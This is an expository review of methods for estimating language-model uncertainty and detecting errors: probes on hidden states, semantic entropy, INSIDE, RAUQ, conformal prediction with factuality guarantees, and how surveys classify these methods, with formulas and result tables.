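Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. All these components add their outputs to the vector:

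$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_c \Delta h_c^{(\ell)}$$

Here *h*⁽ˡ⁾ is the *hidden state* after layer *ℓ*, and Δ*h* is the update from component *c*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a raw score for each possible next token. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Researchers run the model on a set of questions and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer. They mark each answer right or wrong and fit the probe to predict the mark. The simplest probe, logistic regression, gives each number in the hidden state a weight:

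$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training the probe sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new questions. Kadavath and colleagues instead trained the whole model to produce P(IK).

### True and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used 6,084 sentences on six topics, some true ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and some false (the same sentence with 34 instead of 1). They recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each sentence, trained a small neural network on five topics to tell true sentences from false ones, and tested it on the sixth. They tried five layers, from the middle one to the last.

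In LLaMA 2, the middle layer worked best, with an average accuracy of 83%. Accuracy was 92% for sentences about cities but 69% for those about chemical elements. In Meta's older OPT model, the 20th of 32 layers was best, at 71%. The same classifier reached only 54% with vectors from BERT, a smaller language model, so the wording of the sentences was a poor guide to whether they were true.

The probe did less well on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. The best layer was now the 28th, where the AUROC was 0.76 but accuracy was only 64% because the probe classified too many sentences as true. After Azaria and Mitchell used some of these sentences to choose a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The probe's scores still ranked true sentences above false ones to some extent, but they could no longer be read as probabilities.

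### Predicting semantic entropy without sampling

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, so they needed no reference answers. They sampled ten answers to each training question and classified the resulting entropy as high or low. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict this label from the hidden state of one separate answer. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to generating an answer.

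The probes were tested on the last token of the answer and on the last token of the question. The question's last token comes before the model has written anything, so a system that probed there could decline a question without generating an answer. The probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of the answer, and slightly less well at the end of the question.

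Kossen and colleagues used these probes to find wrong answers and compared them with probes trained to predict correctness in six settings. The settings covered five models and both short and sentence-length answers. On familiar datasets, the difference in average AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probes to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probes. On unfamiliar datasets, the entropy probes scored higher in every setting, by 0.022 to 0.105. Sampling ten answers and computing semantic entropy directly worked better than either kind of probe.

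One possible reason is that a correctness probe learns which subjects the model is good at, which doesn't help with new subjects. The entropy probe did respond to what the model could work out. When the researchers added a helpful passage to each trivia question, LLaMA 2's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and the probe's predicted chance of high entropy fell, even though it had been trained without such passages.

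Like semantic entropy, the probe also misses mistakes that the model repeats consistently, because the probe learns during training to treat the hidden states behind them as signs of certainty.

### INSIDE: the spread of hidden states

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, still sample ten answers but compare their hidden states instead of their text, so they need no separate model to judge meaning. They take the middle layer's hidden state at the last token of each answer and compute a matrix Σ of the covariances between answers. The *EigenScore* is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues *λ* of this matrix, after adding a small constant *α* to its diagonal:

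$$E(x) = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

If two answers have identical hidden states with variances of 1, and *α* is 0.001, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001 and the score is −3.11. If the hidden states are instead uncorrelated, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0, which means more uncertainty. Like semantic entropy, this score is question-level.

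The table shows the AUROC for the first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

| Dataset | Perplexity | Word overlap among samples | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

The gain was large on the first two datasets and absent on TriviaQA, where most answers are a word or two long. How a correct answer was defined made about as much difference as the choice of method. On CoQA, the EigenScore's AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.835 when Chen and colleagues raised the word-overlap threshold for a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.7.

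They also tried to reduce confident errors by limiting extreme values in the next-to-last layer while the model generated answers. This raised the EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA only from 0.793 to 0.804, so most confident errors presumably remained.

### RAUQ: attention in a single pass

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, noticed that in a few heads the weight on the preceding token tends to drop when the model makes a factual mistake. They asked Llama 3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, and it answered that he is holding a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. In one head in layer 29, the weight on the preceding token was high throughout the answer except at "falcon",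 where it fell sharply.

Their method, RAUQ, selects the head in each layer with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then computes a running confidence from the token's probability *pᵢ*, the attention weight *aᵢ* and the confidence of the token before:

$$c_i = \alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

Suppose *α* is 0.2, the previous confidence is 0.8 and the token's probability is 0.6. With an attention weight of 0.7, the new confidence is 0.57. If the weight drops to 0.1 and the other values stay the same, the new confidence is 0.18. For each middle layer, RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over the answer. The highest average is the answer's uncertainty score, which requires no labels or extra samples.

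On Llama 3.1 8B, RAUQ increased the average time per answer from 1.16 to 1.17 seconds, while semantic entropy took 6.40 seconds. RAUQ had the best prediction rejection ratio in most comparisons on question answering, summarisation and translation. Supervised methods did slightly better on the kind of data they were trained on, but RAUQ did much better on other data. Many of the errors RAUQ missed were common misconceptions, which a model may have seen often in training.

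The evidence for the attention signal is strongest in base models. For instruction-tuned models, Vazhentsev and colleagues set *α* to 0.9 and replaced the token's probability with an entropy-based measure, so attention contributes much less to the score.

### What each stage of the computation contains

Hidden states, token probabilities and meanings are successive stages of one computation. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues argued that each stage can only lose information from the one before:

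- Adding the component updates together gives the hidden state, but the sum doesn't reveal the separate updates, just as 7 could be 3 + 4 or 2 + 5.
- Converting the hidden state into token probabilities discards its overall length, so doubling every number in the final hidden state leaves the probabilities unchanged.
- Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording, such as the difference between "10 cents" and "$0.10".

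In principle, any score based on a later stage can therefore be computed from an earlier one, but the reverse isn't always true. The information lost between stages matters only if it affects what the score is meant to predict. Losing an answer's wording is usually harmless, because wording usually has no bearing on whether the answer is right. But if two hidden states lead to the same token probabilities and only one of the answers is right, no score based on those probabilities can distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

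Liang and colleagues measured the loss by training probes to predict correctness from four nested sets of features. The smallest set described the meanings of the model's main answer and 20 samples. The next set added token probabilities, the third added hidden states, and the largest added component updates. The added features all came from a single pass over the main answer. The table gives the AUROC for three models on two sets of open questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, and on the multiple-choice set MMLU.

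| Dataset and model | Meanings | + token probabilities | + hidden states | + component updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
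| PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The AUROC mostly rises from left to right, but the gains are small, and on MMLU they are close to zero. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so there is no wording to discard. The largest gains came from adding hidden states for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised the AUROC by 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.036 on PopQA. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state. The much smaller gains for the base version of Qwen fit this explanation, but Llama's gains of only 0.005 and 0.008 don't, since it is also instruction-tuned.

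Every set includes the sampled answers, so the table shows how much internal data adds to sampling, not whether a probe on hidden states could replace it. In Kossen and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar data, such a probe could not replace sampling.

Adding features sometimes lowered the AUROC. With component updates added, it fell from 0.965 to 0.960 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA. The larger set can't contain less information, so the probe must have made worse use of it. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, most of which have little to do with correctness, and a probe needs labelled examples to learn which ones matter. Semantic entropy condenses sampled answers into one relevant number without labels, so in practice the choice is often between generating samples and labelling examples.

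Liang and colleagues also removed the questions on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was least confident. Every set of features became worse at finding the remaining errors, but adding hidden states helped most with these confident errors. This is some evidence that internal states can reveal mistakes that sampling misses.

Four existing methods did no better than the corresponding probes, which had the advantage of training on labels. Semantic entropy performed almost as well as its probe. A simplified RAUQ that kept only one head per layer was furthest behind. INSIDE performed at chance level on MMLU because one-letter answers have nearly identical hidden states.

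### New subjects, languages and models

A probe is useful only if it works on the questions users ask, which may differ from its training data. Most recent studies find that probes perform substantially worse on data that differs from what they were trained on.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers based on individual neurons associated with false answers. For each of five open models, it trained one classifier on each of six subject areas and tested it on all six. Classifiers trained on different areas relied on different neurons and transferred poorly to other areas. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found a similar pattern in whole hidden states. The direction that separated right from wrong answers on factual questions was nearly at right angles to the directions for other types of task, so knowing one revealed little about the others.

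*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) adds trainable vectors to the prompt to make hidden states more informative. This improved results on familiar data in most settings, but neither PEP nor an ordinary probe transferred reliably when trained on two datasets and tested on a third.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that probes were learning superficial features such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. The same answer can appear with either word, with opposite labels, so answer length alone cannot predict the label. The table compares the AUROC of this probe with that of a standard one, both trained only on TriviaQA.

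| Model | Test set | Standard probe | True/False probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| | HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| | PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.687 |
| | HaluEval | 0.694 | 0.710 |
| | PopQA | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.732 |
| | HaluEval | 0.607 | 0.678 |
| | PopQA | 0.585 | 0.573 |

The True/False probe did better in five of the six tests on new datasets, but the reason is uncertain because the two probes also used hidden states from different tokens, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. The design still allows some shortcuts. If short answers are right 70% of the time and long ones 30%, a probe that predicts "True" is accurate after short answers and "False" is accurate after long ones will be right 70% of the time.

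Probes also do worse when the language changes. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was on average 66% lower in Urdu than in English, but the AUROC of probes trained and tested in the same language was only 11% lower. Probes trained in English did much worse in other languages. The average AUROC of an attention-based probe was 0.80 in English and 35% lower in Urdu, which is close to chance. Training on all five languages raised the Urdu AUROC to 0.67, close to the 0.70 of a probe trained only on Urdu.

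A probe trained on one model also can't be used directly on another, because the numbers in their hidden states have different meanings. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this problem by having one fixed "observer" model read text from any generator and applying the probe to the observer's hidden states. The probe checks whether an answer is supported by a supplied passage, and it reached an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering from HaluEval, a dataset it wasn't trained on. But any capable reader can compare an answer with a passage, so this result doesn't show that an observer can tell what another model knows from memory.

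The simplest remedy is often to label some examples from the new task. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* found that about fifty were enough to identify the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, and that adding more hardly improved it.

### Error, difficulty or style

A high AUROC doesn't prove that a probe detects errors. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 trivia questions right, but only 30 of 100 mathematics problems. A probe that detects only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.81 on the combined test, although it would do no better than chance within each subject.

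*Grounding Probes* shows a milder form of this effect. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.894 when the tasks were pooled and 0.859 when AUROC was averaged across tasks. Kossen and colleagues found a similar shortcut in BioASQ, a life-science dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these questions can have few different meanings, so their semantic entropy tends to be low. A probe could therefore score well with LLaMA 2 just by recognising the type of question.

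Reporting results separately for each task controls for differences between tasks, but some questions within a task are still harder than others. A stricter test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so a probe that measures only question difficulty would do no better than chance at telling them apart. The answers could still differ in length and style, which would need a separate check.

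### Learning from labels without internal access

Labelled data can also improve scores for closed models. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) points out that companies normally test a model on labelled examples before using it, and that the same examples can train a confidence estimator.

The method divides the examples into a training set and a reference set. For each training question, it finds the *k* most similar reference questions and records whether the model answered them correctly. A classifier then predicts whether an answer is correct from existing scores such as stated confidence or semantic entropy, the results on the similar questions, and how similar those questions are. With three existing scores and ten similar questions, the classifier has 27 inputs, including averages and standard deviations. Its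 output is a probability, even if the original scores had no fixed scale.

Mbacke and colleagues report that this method consistently outperformed the existing scores across models and datasets, though the best type of classifier depended on the task. The classifier adds little computation because it uses scores the system already computes.

The results on similar questions are the same for every answer to a given question, so any answer-specific signal has to come from the existing scores. The method also relies on new questions resembling the labelled ones. Low similarity can indicate that a question is unfamiliar, but the classifier can't learn how often the model fails on unfamiliar questions if its training set contains none.

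## From 2023: turning scores into decisions with statistical guarantees

The simplest way to act on a confidence score is to set a threshold. The system gives its answer if the confidence is high enough, and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. The best threshold depends on how bad each outcome would be, an idea that *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1970.

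Suppose a wrong answer costs *W* and declining costs *A*. If the confidence *p* is a true probability, answering costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average, so it is cheaper than declining when

$$p > 1 - \frac{A}{W}$$

If a wrong answer costs a help desk $100 and declining to answer costs $20 in lost business, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.80. During the day, the system can also ask an employee, which costs $8 in working time plus an average of $2 because the employee is wrong 2% of the time. This total of $10 raises the threshold to 0.90. An answer with a confidence of 0.85 has an expected cost of $15, so the system should pass the question to an employee during the day and answer it itself at night.

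The rule fails if the confidence is miscalibrated. In Sánchez's test on financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was at least 90% for every answer, but its graded accuracy was 83%. With that model, the daytime rule would pass almost no questions to the employee, and errors would cost about $17 per question, compared with $10 for asking the employee every time.

A developer can instead try different thresholds on labelled questions and keep the one that works best. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) does this with held-out data, without claiming a formal guarantee. A threshold that kept errors to 5% on 200 questions may do worse on the next 200, because some of its success was luck. Conformal prediction adjusts for this.

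### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, 1 − *α*. The share of questions for which it does so is called *coverage*. (In a risk-coverage curve, the same word means the share of questions answered.) Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction. For multiple-choice questions, it works like this:

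1. Set aside *n* labelled questions that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration set.
2. Score each question as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it *q̂*.
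4. For a new question, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q̂*.

Suppose ten calibration questions have scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90, and the target is 80%. Then *k* is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The ninth score is 0.60, so the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.40. If a new question's options have probabilities of 0.48, 0.41, 0.08 and 0.03, the set contains the first two. If one option has a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that option.

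The guarantee follows from counting. If the new question comes from the same source as the other ten, its score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the nine smallest is 9/11, or 82%. Taking the eighth score, which is 80% of ten, would give only 8/11, or 73%. The *n* + 1 in the formula corrects for this. In general, if no scores are tied,

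$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the correct answer}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

A 95% target requires at least 19 examples. With only ten, the method would need the eleventh score, which doesn't exist, so it would have to include every option.

The argument requires the calibration questions and the new question to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from one pool of questions are exchangeable. A threshold calibrated on trivia has no guarantee on medical questions. If the mix of questions changes in a known way, Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to reweight the calibration scores. In one of their examples, infants make up half the patients in the calibration scans but only 5% of real patients.

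The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. In the ten-question example, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets would be 11 percentage points. With 1,000 questions and a 90% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

No assumption about the quality of the model's probabilities is necessary. Poor ones produce large sets, and the guarantee still holds.

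A system could answer only when the set contains a single option, but the 80% guarantee would not carry over to the questions it chose to answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between the probability that a system answers and is wrong, and its error rate when it does answer. If it answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 10 wrong, that probability is 10% but the error rate is 50%. The paper aims to control the error rate, which matters more to users.

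### Sampling until the set probably contains a good answer

Open questions have too many possible answers to list and score, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling. Their method draws one answer at a time and discards it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set or if the model gave it too low a probability. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough.

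If each sample had a known, independent 40% chance of being acceptable, five samples would be enough for a 90% chance of at least one acceptable answer, because 0.6⁵ is about 0.08. The real chance is unknown and varies between questions, so the researchers use labelled examples to choose the three thresholds (for similarity, probability and stopping). They try many combinations and keep those that pass a statistical test. Suppose the sets may miss, meaning they contain no acceptable answer, on at most 30% of questions, and one combination misses on 20 of 100 calibration questions. If its true miss rate were 30%, there would be only about a 2% chance of so few misses. For 25 or fewer misses, the chance would be 16%, so 25 misses would be weak evidence that the combination meets the limit. Testing more combinations requires a stricter test, since one might pass by luck. The guarantee holds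 for at least 95% of calibration sets, whereas the ordinary conformal guarantee is an average over them.

Quach and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA (with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model), news summaries and chest X-ray reports. The average miss rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those produced by always taking the same number of samples.

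The experiments used at most 20 samples per question. If the model fails to produce an acceptable answer in 20 attempts for 30% of questions, no thresholds can achieve 80% coverage. The standard for an acceptable answer also varied, and a summary needed only enough word overlap with a human-written one. The user still has to pick an answer from the set.

### Removing claims until the rest is right

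In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into claims, score each one, remove those below a calibrated threshold, and return the rest as a single text. Their main score is the number of new answers, out of five, that contain the claim, much like the claim-by-claim methods for biographies.

For each labelled calibration answer, they find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. Suppose an answer has true claims scored 0.9 and 0.6 and false claims scored 0.7 and 0.3. The threshold must be just above 0.7, which also removes the true claim at 0.6. As before, they sort these thresholds and use the one in position *k* as the cutoff for new answers. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − *α*, a filtered answer contains no false claims. An empty answer counts as correct.

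The researchers labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets by hand. The figures below are approximate.

| Dataset | Answers with no false claims, before | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25% | 80% | half |
| Google queries (Natural Questions) | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

Later tests on more data removed far more text. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied the same frequency score to GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. At a 90% target, only 24% of the claims remained on average. Learning a better combination of four scores raised this to 39%.

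*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) used smaller open models and scored claims from token probabilities. With an 80% target, the original method removed between 79% and 90% of claims, depending on the model and topic, including more than 80% of the correct ones. Such a guarantee is of little use if the score doesn't separate true claims from false ones.

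Filtering can also make a text incoherent, especially a mathematical solution whose later steps depend on a deleted one. Using a language model to repair the text could introduce new errors. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, therefore choose among complete answers. They ask a language model for its confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier claims are right, and multiply these confidences. Confidences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 give the answer a score of 0.68. The system draws several answers, discards those below a calibrated threshold, and picks at random among the remaining answers and an option to abstain.

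The system always gives abstaining a small weight. If that weight is 0.05, the system abstains 21% of the time when two of ten answers pass, and always abstains when none pass. On biographies and mathematics problems, this method gave more useful responses than filtering at the same target.

### What an average guarantee can hide

The 80% guarantee in the multiple-choice example is an average over questions, known as *marginal coverage*, and not the probability that a particular answer is right. It is the same for the question with one option in its set as for the question with two, although the model was much surer about the question with one. Calibration is also a property of groups of answers.

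Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions are easy and 200 are hard. If the sets contain the correct answer for 780 of the easy questions and 120 of the hard ones, overall coverage is 90%. Coverage on the hard questions is only 60%, so a user who asks one would be wrong to rely on the 90%.

Ideally, a method would reach the target for every individual question, which is called *conditional coverage*. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee this exactly from finite data without strong assumptions. A practical compromise is to run the conformal procedure separately on several groups, which guarantees coverage for each group. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for eight topics. The table shows four of these topics for Google's Gemma 3 12B with an 80% target. Coverage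 here means the share of filtered answers with no false claims.

| Topic | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, separate thresholds | Claims removed, one threshold | Claims removed, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 80% | 81% | 88% |
| Events | 74% | 79% | 79% | 82% |
| Inventions | 86% | 79% | 88% | 82% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 85% | 80% |

The single threshold removed too little from answers about artworks and too much from answers about movies. Separate thresholds corrected both errors, but they require enough labelled answers for every group: eight topics at 1,000 answers each would take 8,000. The system must also know which group a new question belongs to, and coverage can still be low for the hard questions within a group.

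Rubashevskii and colleagues' own method needs no topic labels. A small neural network learns to predict a threshold from a numerical representation of the prompt, and the conformal step corrects the predictions using separate data. Across the eight topics, the average gap between coverage and the target was 6.45 percentage points with a single threshold, 0.50 with a separate threshold for each topic and 0.85 with predicted thresholds. The overall guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor. But results varied more between random splits of the data, and the method removed about as much text overall as a single threshold.

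Cherian and colleagues reduced the loss of text by letting the guarantee vary between questions. For the medical answers, they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims and reported whatever probability they could guarantee that the remaining text was error-free. When GPT-3.5 explained how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee allowed almost all of it to stay.

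Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. The method also guarantees that, among answers in a chosen group with stated probabilities between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% are free of false claims. This is closer to a response-level confidence than a fixed 90% target is, but it applies to the filtered text and still describes a group of answers.

The method needs extra labelled data to learn which level suits each question, and extending the guarantee to more groups can leave fewer claims in the answer. The medical labels were uncertain because GPT-3.5 judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models had written some of the references. On biographies, the scores were so poor at predicting which claims were true that Cherian and colleagues relaxed the target in their main experiments to allow up to three false claims per answer.

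## From 2023: how the surveys sort the methods

Anyone choosing among these methods needs to know what each one requires, such as token probabilities, extra samples or labelled examples. Surveys have often grouped them by other criteria, such as the cause of the uncertainty or the theory behind the formula. The grouping affects which methods readers compare. For example, semantic entropy appears next to perplexity in one survey and next to graph-based scores in another.

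### Where the uncertainty comes from

Two surveys from the summer of 2023 cover language processing in general. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) starts with the reasons people respond differently to the same text. They may interpret it differently, since "the fish is ready to eat" can describe a hungry fish or a cooked one. They may agree on the meaning but want to say different things, especially in an open-ended task such as storytelling. Or they may want to say the same thing but word it differently. A model adds uncertainty through its design, its estimated parameters and any difference between its training data and the text it later receives.

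Baan and colleagues use this list to argue against dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. They say the division confuses whether uncertainty comes from the data or the model with whether anyone can reduce it. Disagreement among the people who write reference answers comes from the data and so normally counts as irreducible, yet clearer instructions can reduce it. Uncertainty about a model's parameters normally counts as reducible, but a developer who considers only one setting of the parameters cannot represent or reduce it.

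In *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) classify uncertainty by where it enters the system. It can come from the input (an ambiguous word, a misspelling, a question unlike the training data) or from the system's architecture, training data and settings. They think these causes are too entangled to separate at the output, and call the result "combined uncertainty". However, they group the methods by type of calculation: calibrated confidence scores, sampling from several versions of a network, and networks that predict a whole distribution. A reader who suspects that ambiguous input is the problem therefore can't look up a method for measuring it. Liang and colleagues point out the same mismatch in several surveys that aim to explain the sources or stages of uncertainty but then group the methods by algorithm.

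*Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces uncertainty through every stage of a model's development and use, from collecting the training text to generating an answer. One source is inconsistent human ratings during post-training. A separate category, "output uncertainty", covers the uncertainty of the person reading the answer, such as a physician who receives several possible diagnoses without supporting evidence. A developer can use the framework as a checklist of things that may have gone wrong, but someone who has only the finished model can't tell from a high uncertainty score whether gaps in the training data or inconsistent ratings caused it.

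By 2025, Liu and colleagues had reduced the sources of uncertainty to four. Input uncertainty comes from incomplete questions, such as "What is the capital of this country?" Reasoning uncertainty builds up over several steps, parameter uncertainty comes from gaps in training, and prediction uncertainty is the variation between sampled answers. Of the 35 entries in their table of methods, 21 fall under prediction uncertainty alone, including perplexity, P(True), conformal prediction and semantic entropy. That category is too broad to help much in choosing a method. The column on how much computation each method needs is more useful, because it separates methods that need one answer from those that need several answers, an additional model or fine-tuning.

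Ou and colleagues, in June 2026, derived their four sources from a formula for how a model produces an answer:

$$y = f_{\text{decoding}}\big(P_{\mathcal{V}}(x,\theta)\big)$$

The question *x* and the parameters *θ* determine the token probabilities *P*, which the decoder turns into the answer *y*. Variation can enter at each of these four points. The scheme treats reasoning uncertainty as the accumulation of these four sources over many steps, not as a fifth source. The formula makes the categories much clearer than in earlier surveys, but some methods don't fit. The table leaves the source blank for P(True), P(IK) and stated confidence, because a model's judgment of its own answer doesn't measure variation at any of the four points.

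### How the methods work

*A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods by how much access to the model they need and by whether the task is generation or classification. White-box methods use token probabilities, internal states or meaning, and many combine two of these. Black-box methods use stated confidence, agreement between answers, or a *surrogate*, which is an open model that answers the same question as the closed one. The surrogate's token probabilities are used in place of those the closed model's provider withholds. This can only work if the two models tend to be unsure about the same things, an assumption that Geng and colleagues say needs more testing.

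In 2024, Huang and colleagues objected that the field relied too much on rules of thumb, and instead sorted the methods by theory into Bayesian inference, ensembles, information theory and verbal expression. This shows where the formulas come from but separates some methods that are almost the same in practice. Semantic entropy comes under information theory, while the graph-based scores of Lin and colleagues come under ensembles. Yet for the ten answers about Australia's capital, the entropy of 0.90 and the degree score of 0.54 are calculated from the same samples and three groups.

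Shorinwa and colleagues returned to sorting methods into practical families: token-level methods, stated confidence, semantic similarity and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour). They criticised Geng and colleagues for saying too little about internal states, and Huang and colleagues for using categories that predate language models. In *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticised all three earlier surveys, mostly for giving too much space to older networks, calibration, benchmarks or applications.

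Xia and colleagues divide the methods into four families, which are verbalising, latent information (token probabilities and hidden states), consistency and semantic clustering. The last two overlap. Xia and colleagues justify a separate clustering family by arguing that consistency methods give a perfect score only when the answers have identical wording, but their consistency family includes methods that compare meanings with an entailment model. They leave out calibration and any method that needs additional data or changes to the model, which excludes trained probes.

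Kang and colleagues surveyed methods for detecting hallucinations, a term that covers unsupported statements as well as false ones. Including unsupported statements matters for systems that answer from supplied documents, because a statement can be true but have no support in those documents. Liang and colleagues, who compare seventeen earlier surveys, benchmarks and position papers, report that Kang and colleagues also sort methods by family and access.

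Liang and colleagues' own scheme, from November 2026, sorts methods by which of the four stages of the computation they use, from component updates to meanings. It also records what varies between repeated runs (the input, the parameters or the sampled output) and what else the method needs, such as an entailment model or labels. Methods at the same stage can need different amounts of computation, as stated confidence and semantic entropy do at the stage of meanings.

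### One method in ten schemes

The table shows where semantic entropy fits in each scheme.

| Survey | Place of semantic entropy | What this shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baan and colleagues | Entropy over sets of equivalent answers | It mixes data and model uncertainty | The cost of sampling |
| Hu and colleagues | Entropy, among calibrated confidence scores | Its link to ordinary entropy | Its need for several answers |
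| Geng and colleagues | White-box, combining token probabilities and meaning | Its two ingredients | The later version that needs only text |
| Huang and colleagues | Information theory | The origin of the formula | Its closeness to graph-based scores |
| Beigi and colleagues | Based on token probabilities | Its use of model internals | Its reliance on agreement |
| Shorinwa and colleagues | Semantic similarity | The comparison of meanings | Its use of token probabilities |
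| Liu and colleagues | Prediction uncertainty; several answers and an additional model | Its cost | How it differs from the other methods in a very large category |
| Xia and colleagues | Semantic clustering | The grouping step | Its overlap with consistency methods |
| Ou and colleagues | Agreement; token-level and decoding uncertainty | Its dependence on sampling | Whether ambiguity or ignorance caused the disagreement |
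| Liang and colleagues | Meanings, with varying output | What information it discards | The cause of the uncertainty |

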